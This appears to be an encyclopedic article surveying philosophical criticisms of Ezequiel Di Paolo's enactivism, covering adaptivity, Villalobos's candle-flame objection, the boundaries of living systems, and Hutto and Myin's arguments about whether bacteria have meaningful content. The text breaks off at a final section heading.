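# Criticisms of Ezequiel Di Paolo's enactivism and his replies

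## What Di Paolo means by autonomy, adaptivity and sense-making

Enactivism is an approach in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. Its supporters hold that cognition is something a living body does in its surroundings, and they reject the older view that the mind is a program working on inner representations of the world. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch first proposed enactivism in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). One branch starts from biology, and its members think that whatever makes a thing alive also explains much of how a thing can have a mind.

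Ezequiel Di Paolo, a leading figure in that branch, has a doctorate in computer science and artificial intelligence from the University of Sussex and is now a research professor in the Basque Country, according to Ikerbasque's profile *Ezequiel Di Paolo*. He has more than 200 publications and co-edited the 2025 annotated edition of Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, as Mind & Life Europe noted in *MLE Friends Talk with Prof Ezequiel Di Paolo* (2026). In his view, agency and meaning arise in systems that produce themselves, can fail to do so, and regulate themselves with respect to that risk. Most objections to him concern the exact terms of that claim.

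### The point of view of a bacterium

Biologists often say that hearts beat in order to pump blood and that bacteria swim in order to feed. Since Kant, many have treated such talk of purposes as a convenient way for observers to describe organisms "as if" they had aims. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argued instead that organisms have an intrinsic teleology, meaning purposes of their own that no designer or observer assigns to them.

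Part of their argument came from the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose account of life centred on metabolism. An organism constantly replaces its matter, and it remains the same individual only by continuing to do so. Its existence therefore depends on its own activity, which can fail. Jonas thought that this need to maintain itself gives even the simplest living thing a perspective, because things can go well or badly for it.

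The rest came from the theory of autopoiesis, which Varela had worked out with the biologist Humberto Maturana in Santiago in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually produces the components that regenerate the network and make it a distinct unit. The standard example is a living cell, whose metabolism makes the membrane that holds in place the chemicals metabolism needs.

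Weber and Varela argued that a system that makes itself has an identity to maintain, and that maintaining it is the system's most basic purpose. Everything the system encounters then helps or hinders that purpose, so a neutral physical environment becomes a world of things to approach or escape. In an example they took from Varela's earlier work, sucrose becomes food only when a bacterium swims towards higher concentrations of it and uses it to stay in existence. On this account, self-production is enough to give a system a purpose, because it is "already and inevitably" a self-affirmation.

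### Why self-production is not enough

Di Paolo shared the aim. What he disputed, in 2005, was that "inevitably".

Autopoiesis is all or nothing. As Maturana and Varela themselves insisted, a system either conserves its self-producing organisation or disintegrates. Autopoiesis can therefore ground only one norm, the difference between being alive and not being alive. It cannot rank two states if the organism is alive in both. Yet the bacterium in the example needs such a ranking, since it is alive in both weak and strong sugar and swims towards the strong. Varela had tried to fill this gap by distinguishing major and minor "breakdowns" in autopoiesis, but Di Paolo replied that a property without degrees cannot have minor breakdowns.

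The fact that a system produces itself also doesn't tell us what it will do when its self-production is threatened. An autopoietic system might have no means of compensating for disturbances and persist only because none occur. It would be fragile and probably short-lived, but it would fit the definition. Nor can an organism regulate its own organisation the way a thermostat regulates temperature, though writers on autopoiesis often made this comparison. A thermostat corrects a temperature that has already strayed, whereas an organism whose organisation has strayed is already dead.

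An animal falling from a cliff illustrates the problem. It is fully alive as it falls, and its cells go on producing themselves, so by the standard of autopoiesis nothing is wrong until it hits the ground. By then it is dead, and there is no longer an animal for anything to be wrong with. Yet the fall is bad for the animal while it is still falling, because of where the fall leads, and autopoiesis alone cannot account for that.

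To repair the theory, Di Paolo kept autopoiesis all or nothing and added a further capacity to it. He rejected the alternative of letting autopoiesis come in degrees, because every difference in what things mean to an organism would then be a difference in how well its metabolism is running. But organisms find meaning in many situations that don't affect metabolic production.

### Adaptivity

Any living system can absorb some disturbance without dying. Its viability is the range of states within which it can keep producing itself. An observer can often estimate parts of this range, such as the blood temperatures a mammal can survive. Adaptivity, in Di Paolo's sense, is the system's capacity to regulate where it is within this range and which way it is moving.

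An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to the environment. It need not handle every threat, so an adaptive cell may cope well with hunger but have no defence against an unfamiliar poison. The system must regulate itself when its states come sufficiently close to the limits of viability, but it may ignore small fluctuations far from those limits. It has to distinguish tendencies that lead towards the limit from those that lead away from it, and act on them accordingly. This must turn dangerous tendencies into safe ones, or at least bring them closer to being safe, so that the system does not reach the limit still heading outwards.

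Suppose a bacterium has an internal store of energy and can live with anything from 10 to 100 units (the numbers are invented). It now has 30 units and is losing 1 a minute, so if nothing changes, it will die after 20 minutes. Until then it is autopoietic, and no less so at 11 units than at 30.

In an adaptive cell in the same position, the fall triggers a change in how the cell swims after five minutes, when the store is at 25 units. The cell moves up the sugar gradient and takes in more than it uses, so the store begins to rise by 1 unit a minute. At minute 20, when its unresponsive twin dies, it has 40 units. If it had only slowed the fall to 0.2 units a minute, it would have lived for 75 minutes after minute 5 instead of 15. That would be an improvement, but to meet the definition in full the cell would still have to halt the fall by the time the store reached 10.

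Di Paolo requires both self-monitoring and regulation, and the example shows why neither is enough alone. A cell that registers its falling store but can do nothing about it still dies at minute 20, like the other. Another cell might swim the same way however full its store is, and usually reach sugar. It may live for a long time, but Di Paolo wanted the organism itself to distinguish getting better from getting worse, and nothing in this cell's workings does that. An observer who calls the sugar good for the cell is relying on their own knowledge of what keeps bacteria alive.

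The cell also has to draw this distinction in the present. Di Paolo accepts Maturana's principle of structural determinism, on which outside events trigger changes in a system but the system's own structure determines what those changes are. A death 20 minutes away can't trigger a change now, so the tendency towards death must leave some trace in the cell's current chemistry. For instance, the level of some substance might trail behind that of the store, so that a gap between the two marks a fall. Using a present trace as a sign of the future involves no foresight, and the sign can be wrong.

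Adaptivity let Di Paolo give Varela's "breakdown" a defensible meaning, as a tendency towards the limit of viability. A breakdown is more severe the less time the organism has to reverse it and the more effort that takes. Adaptivity also let him define sense-making as an organism's evaluation of its encounters by what they mean for its own continuation. Autopoiesis supplies the norm, and adaptivity gives the organism access to where it stands in relation to that norm. Sugar is good for the hungry cell, and more is better than less, because the cell's own operation responds differently to more and less sugar according to how each affects its viability.

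For decades, biologists studying chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria along chemical gradients, assumed that hungry and well-fed cells follow a gradient in the same way. In their 2014 handbook chapter *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson cite evidence that this assumption is often wrong. In some species, a chemical that excites the same sensors as a food does not attract the cell if the cell cannot metabolise it. Blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops the cells from moving towards it but does not affect their response to others. Matthew Egbert, working with Di Paolo and Xabier Barandiaran, also built a computer model in which a self-sustaining cycle of reactions modulates swimming. The simulated bacteria sought out resources, avoided substances that inhibit metabolism, and stopped seeking resources when they were abundant.

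This is good evidence for the species in question, and the model shows that the mechanism could work. The evidence does not apply to a bacterium that climbs every sugar gradient regardless of its own condition. Such a cell tracks sugar, but it is much less clear that it also tracks its own viability.

### Behaviour and agency

A cell and its surroundings mostly affect each other in ways other than the cell swimming up gradients. Currents push the cell about, salts enter it, and waste leaks out. Maturana and Varela call this mutual perturbation structural coupling, so long as the system keeps its organisation. The relation is symmetrical, so one could equally say that the surroundings are coupled with the cell.

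Di Paolo uses the word "behaviour" only for an asymmetrical relation in which the organism regulates its own coupling with its environment. If a current sweeps the starving bacterium into a patch of sugar, its store recovers, but the cell has only undergone a change in its coupling. The cell regulates that coupling when its falling store changes how it swims. This regulation involves two loops. In the first, the cell's movement affects how much sugar it encounters, and the sugar affects the cell. The second adjusts the first according to the cell's viability.

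Di Paolo therefore defines an agent as an adaptive system that also regulates its coupling with the environment. A cell that met every shortage by slowing down its internal chemistry would be adaptive, but it would not be an agent. In later work he made the definition less dependent on metabolism. Any autonomous organisation now qualifies if it adaptively regulates its coupling and helps to sustain itself by doing so, which means the definition relies heavily on what counts as autonomous.

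### Autonomy and precariousness

Di Paolo needed a broader notion than autopoiesis because metabolism doesn't determine much of what animals and people care about. His favourite example was habit. A habit can sustain itself through the activity it prompts, and it can be bad for the body. By 2009 he had therefore located the source of norms in autonomy, by which he meant operational closure under precarious conditions. He treated autopoiesis as one instance of autonomy, perhaps the most fundamental.

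Di Paolo and Thompson explain operational closure with a procedure. A scientist observes a number of processes and interferes with them one by one. Whenever stopping process A makes process B stop too, she draws an arrow from A to B to record that A enables B. She draws no arrow if A merely affects B. For example, turning down a thermostat changes a room's temperature, but unplugging the air conditioning stops temperature regulation, so only the unplugging reveals an enabling relation. A set of processes is operationally closed if each process has an arrow coming in from another member of the set and an arrow going out to another member.

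A cell has this kind of closure because its membrane enables reactions whose catalysts would otherwise drift apart, and those reactions make the components that repair the membrane. A closed network can still depend heavily on things outside it. The sun, for example, enables the processes in a plant but isn't part of their network, because it doesn't depend on them. A scientist chooses which processes to look at, and she may miss the closure if she ignores the membrane, but her choice doesn't determine whether the processes form a closed network. This matters to Di Paolo because a purpose that depended on someone's choice of description would be the "as if" purpose that Weber and Varela had set out to replace.

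Closure alone is easy to achieve, however. A cellular automaton is a grid of simple units that a computer updates by fixed rules. Each unit's resting state may depend on its neighbours' resting states and help to maintain them in turn, which is enough for a closed network. Di Paolo objects that such patterns do nothing to keep the rules going, since the rules would operate just the same without them.

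So Di Paolo added precariousness, the condition of processes that would run down or stop without the network that sustains them. Di Paolo and Thompson argue that closure doesn't already imply this, because a process that depends on others in the network can also have support from outside it. If that outside support would keep the process running once the network had gone, the process belongs to the closed network but isn't precarious. A process is precarious if it would stop in the circumstances that the network's absence would create, not merely because all material things eventually decay.

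A system that meets both conditions is never at rest. Each of its processes tends to stop, which would kill the organism if the other processes did not counteract that tendency. To keep going, the system needs matter and energy from outside. Jonas had described metabolism in much the same way, but Di Paolo adds a condition that someone could in principle test for.

The condition may not be entirely clear. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguished three kinds of fragility within it: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. They studied how these relate in a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of the Game of Life, a famous cellular automaton. Di Paolo saw a need for this analysis only late, which suggests that the one word had been used with several meanings.

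### Where the critics attack

The claim about purpose is the most open to criticism. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living systems*, deny that the dynamics between organism and environment justify the teleological terms enactivists use to describe them. Mario Villalobos has argued this with the example of a candle flame, which also seems to sustain itself under precarious conditions. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin criticize the claim about meaning. They accept that simple organisms are directed at things in the world, but deny that the organisms' states have content, that is, that they represent the world in a way that could be true or false. The remaining dispute concerns machines. Di Paolo and Thompson hold that a program can partly model precariousness but never fully capture it, and that a computer "does not typically work in this way". Critics ask why what a system is made of, and how easily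 it falls apart, should determine whether it can be an agent.

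## Villalobos's candle flame and the question of purpose in living things

Nobody thinks that lightning chooses its path to the ground, or that a candle flame consumes wax in order to stay alight. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward open *Living systems* with examples like these and ask why anyone should describe a bacterium differently. They argue that the facts enactivists cite about how organisms interact with their surroundings don't show that organisms have purposes, though they don't try to prove that organisms have none.

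They contrast two attitudes to life. On the "naturalistic" attitude, which they find in Maturana, living things, like everything else in nature, have no goals, make no choices and answer to no standard of good or bad. On the "existentialist" attitude, which comes from Jonas, humans are living beings who know from the inside what it is to have aims, so there is no reason to assume that other living beings have none. They mostly examine passages from Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007), but they name Di Paolo among those they criticize.

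### From the circle to the candle

Thompson contrasts a cell, which determines its own behaviour, with a bank machine, which people design and control from outside. Villalobos and Ward answer with Maturana's structural determinism. Pressing the button on a washing machine starts the wash, but the machine's construction determines what happens next. The same is true of a bank machine, a cell or a stone. If every physical system determines its own changes in this sense, doing so can't give a cell a purpose that a bank machine lacks.

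Villalobos and Ward next consider closure. A bacterium's movement changes how much sugar reaches its receptors, and the sugar changes how the bacterium moves. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whom Thompson quotes with approval, had said of such exchanges that nobody can say "which started first", the stimulus or the response. Villalobos and Ward think this admission seriously weakens Thompson's position, because a circle lacks the beginning, end and direction that an arrow has. If activity runs from the sensors to the motor organs, out through the surroundings and back to the sensors, nothing in the loop makes the surroundings the part at which the rest aims.

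Maturana had already concluded that for a living system operating as a closed system, "there is no inside or outside", and that the environment "exists only for an observer". According to Villalobos and Ward, it looks otherwise to us because we stand in the gap between an animal's motor organs and its senses, so we see its activity as directed at the place where we are standing. Similarly, whether a moving object is approaching or receding depends on the observer's position, not on the object's own workings.

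Thompson's bacterium responds selectively to sucrose because of how its body is built, and he thinks this makes sucrose significant as food. But a flame is selective too. It needs an oxidising gas, such as oxygen or nitrogen dioxide, while argon plays no part in its burning. Nobody concludes that the flame seeks or values oxygen. The water in Villalobos's mug is also selective, taking up material from the tea leaves but not from the tea bag, and so is the fabric of Ward's chair, which responds to his weight but not to his hair colour.

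As Villalobos and Ward allow, closure and selectivity might still produce purpose together, even if neither does so alone. Their argument is therefore a demand that enactivists explain why the combination should make a difference, rather than a refutation. They also doubt that the flame lacks closure, since it changes the gases around it as much as they change it.

They are probably right about the flame. Its heat melts the wax, the melted wax climbs the wick and vaporises, and the burning vapour supplies the heat. If any one of these processes stops, the others stop too. Di Paolo's test for operational closure requires this kind of mutual dependence. The processes also seem to be precarious, because they die out once the network has gone. A theory of purpose that required only closure and precariousness would have trouble excluding the candle flame.

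The circle argument is weaker than the candle argument. It concerns the loop of sensing and moving, whereas Di Paolo's operational closure concerns enabling relations, and some things do lie outside a network of those. Sugar is outside a bacterium's network, just as the sun is outside a plant's. Enactivists therefore have a boundary that no observer has to draw, but this doesn't yet show that the cell has a purpose. The cell depends on sugar that doesn't depend on it, and the flame depends on oxygen in the same one-sided way.

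### What Di Paolo had already conceded

Di Paolo does not appear to have published a direct reply to the 2015 paper. His best answer is his earlier concept of adaptivity, a system's capacity to tell whether it is heading towards the limits of its viability and to act accordingly. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity only to say that they will not review it. Yet Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, had already granted much of their case by treating structural coupling as symmetrical and only its regulation as asymmetrical.

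Di Paolo (2008) uses a diagram in *Extended Life* to make the point against his own side as much as against roboticists. Roboticists often call a system an agent when it is merely marked off by convention and interacts with its environment. According to Di Paolo, even a system that sustains itself is not an agent if nothing in it regulates that interaction. A candle flame sustains itself, but it is hard to find anything in it that regulates its interaction with its environment.

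Suppose the oxygen in a room is slowly running out. As the flame weakens, so does the column of hot air above it, which then draws in less fresh air at the base, so the flame gets even less oxygen. A hungry bacterium, in species where metabolism affects swimming, changes how it swims and so tends to find more food. An experimenter could establish this difference without holding any view about purpose. Villalobos and Ward left aside adaptivity, the one feature Di Paolo had introduced to draw the distinction between living things and flames that they say nobody has drawn.

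Hurricanes may be a harder case. Di Paolo intends his definition of adaptivity to be very general, and it covers systems that adapt to only a few disturbances, or only in a rough statistical sense. Villalobos (2019), in *Living beings as autopoietic bodies*, cites work by Simon McGregor and Nathaniel Virgo for the view that hurricanes seem to show a form of adaptation. To exclude hurricanes, Di Paolo would have to show that they are merely robust, meaning that they withstand disturbances without distinguishing dangerous tendencies from safe ones. He would need evidence about hurricanes to show this, because it doesn't follow from the definition.

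### Whether regulation is only more mechanism

Even if the bacterium regulates itself and the flame does not, a defender of Villalobos and Ward can raise the same objection to regulation. They can say that the regulation running from the cell's energy store to its swimming and back is another loop of chemical steps, and that adding one loop to another does not create a purpose. Di Paolo can't reply that regulation is something more than the chemistry, because he requires adaptivity to obey structural determinism.

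The arrangement is also not unique to living things. Di Paolo traces the idea of a second, regulating loop to the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. In the 1940s Ashby built the homeostat, an electrical machine that changed its own settings whenever certain variables went outside fixed limits. It regulated its interactions, but hardly anyone would say it cared how they went.

Di Paolo answers that a feedback device serves a purpose set from outside, while a self-producing system generates the norm by which its own regulation succeeds or fails. Ashby chose the limits of the homeostat, just as a householder chooses the temperature at which a thermostat switches on the heating. If the room freezes, the householder's purpose has not been met, but the thermostat may be undamaged. The range of conditions in which a bacterium can live follows from the way the bacterium produces itself, not from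 anyone's choice, and a bacterium that leaves that range no longer exists.

This provides much of the explanation that Villalobos and Ward asked for. A self-producing network can break down, and selective coupling means that some encounters affect whether it survives. Regulation then makes the system's behaviour depend on whether those encounters help or threaten its survival. The claim that these features matter more together than apart is not mysterious.

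But a strict naturalist can accept all of it and still deny that the bacterium has a purpose. The bacterium stops existing outside a certain range. It contains a mechanism that tends to keep it inside that range, and the mechanism lasts only as long as the bacterium does. None of this implies that ceasing to exist would be *bad* for the bacterium. Di Paolo holds that the significance of sugar, unlike a chemical reaction, is a relational fact, which we can appreciate only when there is an organism for which the sugar's effects make sense as good or bad. The naturalist will answer that oxygen's importance to a flame is also a relational fact, and that Di Paolo, not the cell, supplies the words "good" and "bad".

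The importance of this dispute depends on what "norm" means. If it means only that a system produces itself, can fail to, and regulates itself against that failure, then enactivists have a usable distinction between bacteria and flames, and a follower of Maturana can object to little besides the vocabulary. But many enactivists also want to say that the bacterium has a point of view and some kind of concern for itself, and they have drawn on Jonas to support this.

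### Reading human experience into bacteria

Villalobos and Ward challenged that support in their 2016 paper *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science Reappraising Enactivism's Jonasian Turn*. Jonas inferred from human experience that every organism has a rudimentary concern for its own preservation and a desire for whatever promotes its well-being. Villalobos and Ward call this inference anthropomorphic and argue that Jonas knew it was. On their reading, he understood that his project conflicted with the rule of scientific method against unexplained natural purposes. They argue that enactivists must either give up the inference from human experience to all of life or describe a kind of science that could accommodate it. They also sketch a version of Maturana's theory as a way to study experience without the inference.

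Several commentaries appeared alongside the article. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* makes the objection that matters most for Di Paolo, which is that Villalobos and Ward overlook the attempts of enactivists in Varela's tradition to give a rigorous scientific justification for their talk of purposes. The point holds for adaptivity, because its definition refers to states, limits and tendencies, and a biologist could apply it to a cell without knowing Jonas's work.

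Di Paolo is not entirely clear of the charge, though. In a note to *Extended Life* he recommends precariousness partly because it presents life as "inherently restless", which he finds more fitting to "our experience of life". Jonas appeals to experience in the same way. In another note he concedes that, to apply the definition of adaptivity, observers must agree on how to measure viability, and that their agreement must reflect what is dangerous for the organism. Scientists ordinarily agree on scales, but checking a scale against a notion of danger *for the organism* is harder to defend to someone who doubts that anything is good or bad for a bacterium.

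*Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* argues that the word "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous, and that this ambiguity leaves the critics' own Maturanian proposal open to the charge of anthropomorphism too. *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* defends a "modern" anthropomorphism that seems compatible with the variety of approaches in today's life sciences. *Can the Lived Experience of Living Beings Be Approached through Inference?* (2016) argues that neither Jonas's inference nor Maturana's solves the problem, and that philosophers should start by analysing our own basic experience of being alive.

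These replies may well show that Villalobos and Ward's starting point is no less questionable than Jonas's. That would reassure enactivists somewhat, but it would not be evidence that bacteria are concerned about anything.

### Where a living thing ends

Di Paolo's answer to the naturalist assumes a definite system that can fail, so it matters where that system ends. The philosopher Michael Wheeler had raised this question some years before Villalobos's candle flame example. He came to it from the extended mind hypothesis, Andy Clark and David Chalmers's proposal that things outside the head can be part of a person's thinking. Wheeler argued that if cognition belongs to living systems, and a living system ends at its membrane, then cognition must happen inside the organism. He concluded that enactivism is "internalist" and incompatible with the extended mind hypothesis.

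In his own reply, *Extended Life*, Di Paolo accepted that the two views are incompatible but rejected Wheeler's reason. For Di Paolo, cognition is the regulation of a relation between a system and its world, and a relation has no location, just as examining a baby alone can't reveal that she is a twin. The system that regulates this relation also need not coincide with the organism. A self-sustaining habit, for instance, may include parts of the nervous system, the rest of the body and the surroundings. Its limits are those of the precarious, operationally closed network, whether or not they match the skin.

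He thought the real problem was that supporters of the extended mind thesis ask where cognition is before they have said what it is. Their usual test is whether we would call a process cognitive if it happened in the head, which brings back the boundary they wanted to remove.

His best example is the water boatman, an insect that can breathe underwater because tiny hairs on its abdomen trap a bubble of air. As the insect uses up oxygen, the pressure difference draws more into the bubble from the water, so the bubble could work indefinitely. Di Paolo suggested that in cases like this, where the insect and the bubble depend on each other, we might call the living system itself extended.

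Villalobos and Razeto-Barry (2020), in *Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?*, reject extensions of this kind. They admit that the original wording of the theory of autopoiesis allows them, but they think the theory's purpose was always to pick out discrete bodies. They write in the abstract that living beings normally form part of broader autopoietic systems that include the environment. An organism does not become that broader system by taking part in it.

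By a "body" they mean something with properties that stop its components from dispersing. A bacterium, for example, has a membrane and a cohesive cytoplasm. Villalobos adds that in a living thing the chemical production and the body must each make the other possible, and several familiar examples fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

| System | Network of chemical production? | Keeps its components together? | Alive, for Villalobos? |
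|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candle flame | Yes | No | No |
| Hurricane | No | Yes | No |
| Earth with its ecological cycles | Yes | Yes, but gravity would do so anyway | No |

Villalobos now classes the candle flame as an autopoietic system that is not alive. This is awkward for Weber and Varela, who held that self-production is enough for purpose, because it implies that a flame has a purpose. Di Paolo is better placed because he requires adaptivity for a system to make sense of its world. But he also says that autonomy supplies the norm and that adaptivity only gives the system access to it. Taken literally, this leaves the flame with a norm that it can do nothing about. He could argue that a flame makes no boundary and so is not autopoietic, but that would not help if it still counts as autonomous. It would be simpler to say that a norm exists only where a system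 can act on the difference the norm marks, and this would require little change to his view.

Di Paolo's most direct exchange with Villalobos is his commentary *Why Do We Build the Wall?* (2019). According to Villalobos, Di Paolo objected that the theory neglects the relational, context-dependent nature of living beings and leaves borderline cases unresolved. He also returned to the example of the insect and its bubble. Stapleton (2019), in *Putting Autopoietic Bodies Under Pressure*, also raised the issue of context. She argued that we can judge whether something resists dispersal only against certain background conditions, so it is unclear whether the systems Villalobos and Razeto-Barry exclude fail the test. Virgo (2019), in *The necessity of extended autopoiesis*, kept the view that an organism is a network extending beyond its body, and treated the body as a biological solution to the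 problem of keeping that organism distinct from its environment and from other organisms.

Villalobos replied that everything, including bodies, depends on background conditions. He requires only that some property of the system be necessary to hold it together in the conditions we are observing. He considers the bubble vital to the insect but not part of its autopoietic body. Without it, the insect dies from lack of oxygen, but its cells and tissues do not scatter. The bubble also transports oxygen but produces nothing. He accepts that the insect's physiology extends into the bubble, but not that the living being does.

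He responded to borderline cases by withdrawing his claim to have defined life. He argued that "a living being is an autopoietic body" should work like "water is H₂O", as a statement of what a natural kind fundamentally is. River water contains plenty besides H₂O, and chemists can't name the exact instant when atoms become a water molecule, but nobody rejects the formula for those reasons.

The comparison deals well with vague cases, but the bubble is not one. Both sides agree about what it does, and their two criteria still classify it differently. Chemists accept that water is H₂O because this explains much of how water behaves, so Villalobos would need to show that cohesion explains more about living things than precarious closure does. His test is also somewhat lenient about time. A suffocated insect's tissues eventually break down because the metabolism that maintained them has stopped.

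Even if Villalobos's criterion is right, it does not settle the dispute about purpose. In a note, he says that his phrase about a bacterium "keeping" its components together is shorthand and does not mean that the bacterium is an agent with an aim. His bacterium differs from a flame because it holds together, and from a crystal because it has chemical production. Since crystals also hold together and flames also have chemical production, he can distinguish living things from the rest of nature without supposing that anything goes well or badly for them. Di Paolo must suppose this when he calls sugar good for the cell.

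## Hutto and Myin on whether a bacterium's world has meaning

Even if Villalobos and Ward are wrong, and sugar really is good for a hungry bacterium, the sugar may not mean anything to the bacterium. Di Paolo thinks it does, because the bacterium evaluates what it meets, which he calls sense-making. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin agree with him that not all minds work on inner representations. But in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they deny that basic minds have any content, and they suspect that enactivists who talk about meaning are reintroducing it.

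### The hard problem of content

A tree trunk gains rings as the tree ages. This is covariance, a regular connection that lets anyone who knows about it learn about one thing from the other. Froese (2014), in his review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, uses the tree to show what covariance leaves out. In a severe drought a tree may add no ring, and a forester who counts the rings will get its age wrong, but the tree has made no mistake because its rings are not a claim about its age.

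A state with content represents things as being a way they might not be, so it can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. A forester's belief about a tree's age has content, while the tree's rings only covary with its age. Hutto and Myin hold that covariance is the only kind of information that natural science lets us find in simple minds, and that covariance alone cannot make a state true or false. They call this the hard problem of content and argue that no naturalistic theory has solved it.

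The best attempts appeal to natural selection. According to teleosemantics, a family of theories associated with Ruth Millikan, evolution gives the parts of organisms functions, which they can fail to perform. For example, part of a frog's visual system has the function of making the frog snap at flies. If the frog snaps at a pellet instead, something has gone wrong, which looks like the beginning of an account of error.

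In his review of *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin's second book, Thompson (2018) explains how they use an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to block the next step. We can't call the frog's state false until we know what it represents. The pellet makes it false if it represents a fly, but true if it represents a small, moving black dot. Where frogs evolved, the dots were usually flies, so selection would have favoured the same snapping either way. Fodor argues that natural selection is sensitive to how many flies a frog swallows, and "not what description" it swallows them under.

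Hutto and Myin conclude that the frog doesn't represent the fly under any description. In their view, content comes only with public language and the social practice of making claims, and much of human cognition lacks it too. Alksnis (2016), in another review of the first book, objects that they never explain how language produces content. Learning to use a fork or chopsticks is also a social practice, but it doesn't seem to produce anything true or false. This is a serious gap in their theory of human minds, but it doesn't support the claim that a bacterium has content.

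### Two complaints about sense-making

Hutto and Myin first object to the vocabulary enactivists use when they say that organisms interpret their surroundings, generate meaning and "bring forth" a world. Kee (2018), in *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism*, quotes Hutto and Myin's rejection of any idea that the responses of basic minds "create, carry, and consume meanings". If a cell interprets a chemical as food, it can presumably misinterpret one, and then it has states that can be true or false, with no explanation of how it acquired them.

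Enactivists had given Hutto and Myin some reason to worry. *The Embodied Mind* describes Bittorio, a cellular automaton that its designers placed among random 1s and 0s. Its patterns changed with what it encountered, and Varela, Thompson and Rosch called this a minimal kind of interpretation, though they admitted it was far from the kind that depends on experience. Bittorio seems to show only covariance. Di Paolo's later conditions rule it out as a sense-maker because nothing in it is precarious. Still, a reader who started with the 1991 book could fairly wonder what "interpretation" meant.

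The second complaint is that enactivists are too quick to attribute sense-making to simple organisms. Hutto and Myin don't find it plausible that the simplest living things make sense of anything, and prefer to speak of "informationally sensitive responses to natural signs". Paulo De Jesus makes the same criticism. According to Kee, De Jesus traces the problem to phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view, and urges enactivists to abandon phenomenology. Kee replies that De Jesus's objections mostly concern Jonas, whose views don't represent phenomenology as a whole.

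In the second complaint, Hutto and Myin object to how much enactivists credit simple creatures with. They do not claim that bacteria have no minds at all. In one way, they attribute minds more freely than enactivists do. Froese points out that they describe insects and simple robots in nearly the same terms, whereas enactivists of Di Paolo's kind reserve basic minds for living things.

### Past selection and present need

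Hutto and Myin need a way to say that a bacterium's swimming is directed at sugar, and not just caused by it. They adapt teleosemantics by removing its account of semantic content, and call the result teleosemiotics. On this view, a response is directed at a thing if it has the biological function of targeting that thing, and it has this function because of what the response did for the organism's ancestors. They call this directedness "ur-intentionality", and it has no content that could be true or false.

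Hutto had earlier presented the idea as common ground. In *Philosophy of mind's new lease on life* (2011), a commentary on Thompson's work, he stressed how close Thompson's account of basic cognition was to a more modest teleosemantics, and gave reasons for "wanting to go Thompson's way".

Hutto and Myin derive the standard of success from the history of the organism's lineage, while Di Paolo derives it from how the organism keeps itself going now. For him, sugar matters to the cell because the cell needs it, whatever happened to its ancestors.

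Froese argues that past selection can't explain how an organism responds to anything, since only its current processes can explain that. He's right about the mechanism, but Hutto and Myin can reply that they were explaining what the response is for, and that a biologist can describe the mechanism separately. Thompson objects instead that Hutto and Myin don't address the arguments enactivists have made for years that selection is not enough to account for biological norms.

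Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo's collaborator on the bacterial model, has defended autonomy against enactivists who try to do without it. He argues that a history explains behaviour only if it has left traces in something that now behaves, and that a theory of autonomy identifies what that something is. He also challenges Hutto and Myin's definition of content, under which any state with specified conditions of satisfaction has content. He thinks nothing can be directed at anything without such conditions, but that a system that has to maintain itself can set them without storing a representation of them.

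This reply exposes an ambiguity in "conditions of satisfaction", which can mean the conditions under which a belief is true or those under which an attempt, such as a search for food, succeeds. Hutto and Myin have a strong argument against attributing the first kind to simple organisms. Their argument is much weaker against the second, and they need something like it themselves, because a biological function can also go unfulfilled.

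### What the enactivists give up

Di Paolo's most direct published comment on Hutto and Myin's book is about their name for his approach, "autopoietic enactivism". In a chapter, he and Thompson call the name "potentially misleading" because the main advances, including adaptivity, extend the original theory of autopoiesis or even depart from it. The chapter is also relevant to the first complaint, although they don't present it as a reply. They write that basic cognition is not a matter of representing states of affairs, and that an organism establishes what is relevant to it because it has an identity to maintain and could always fall apart.

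Di Paolo has continued to use the word "meaning". In *Sensorimotor Life*, Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran (2017) offer a theory of action and perception without representations and an account of "sensorimotor meaning". Di Paolo evidently doesn't think that this account commits him to representations. The following year, he and two other co-authors extended the approach to language in *Linguistic Bodies*. In *Propostas enativas e a questão da continuidade entre formas de cognição*, Huffermann and Noguez contrast that book with Hutto and Myin's division between basic and higher cognition, which they think the book removes.

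Di Paolo's allies disagree about how much to concede. Froese accepts that anyone who consistently rejects representations has to stop talking about the "content" of perceptual experience, and he blames some of the trouble on his own side's careless language. Thompson wants to keep the word. He takes the content of a perception to include how a thing appears to an agent, given what the agent can do and cares about, and he thinks none of this requires an inner state that stands for the thing. Hutto and Myin call that usage "lax and liberal". Neither Froese nor Thompson believes in inner representations at this level, so they disagree mostly about whether to keep using the word "content".

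Kee thinks more is at stake. He argues that Hutto and Myin missed the phenomenological sense of a sentence they quoted from Thompson about organisms enacting their environments, though they said they agreed with its substance. He illustrates what they lose with an experiment by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who put a banana out of reach beyond the bars of a chimpanzee's cage. After many failures the chimpanzee, Tschego, sat down, looked around, noticed a small tree lying behind her, broke off a branch and pulled the banana in. The branch had been in view before, but now she saw it differently. Kee doubts that such a change can be described in terms of covariance.

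But the example doesn't support the claim that a bacterium's world has meaning, and Kee doesn't think it should. He faults enactivists for using "sense-making" in the same sense for creatures that feel and creatures that don't. Thompson denies that single cells are sentient but still gives them a "perspective" in a phenomenological sense. Kee points out that even if chemistry can't be reduced to physics, molecules needn't have a point of view. Likewise, a cell doesn't have a point of view just because it needs its own level of description. He would reserve sense-making, in the phenomenological sense, for sentient animals. He thereby concedes much of the second complaint. This doesn't affect Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity, which never mentions experience, but it makes "point of view" at best a loose way of describing a cell.

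### Whether a bacterium can be wrong

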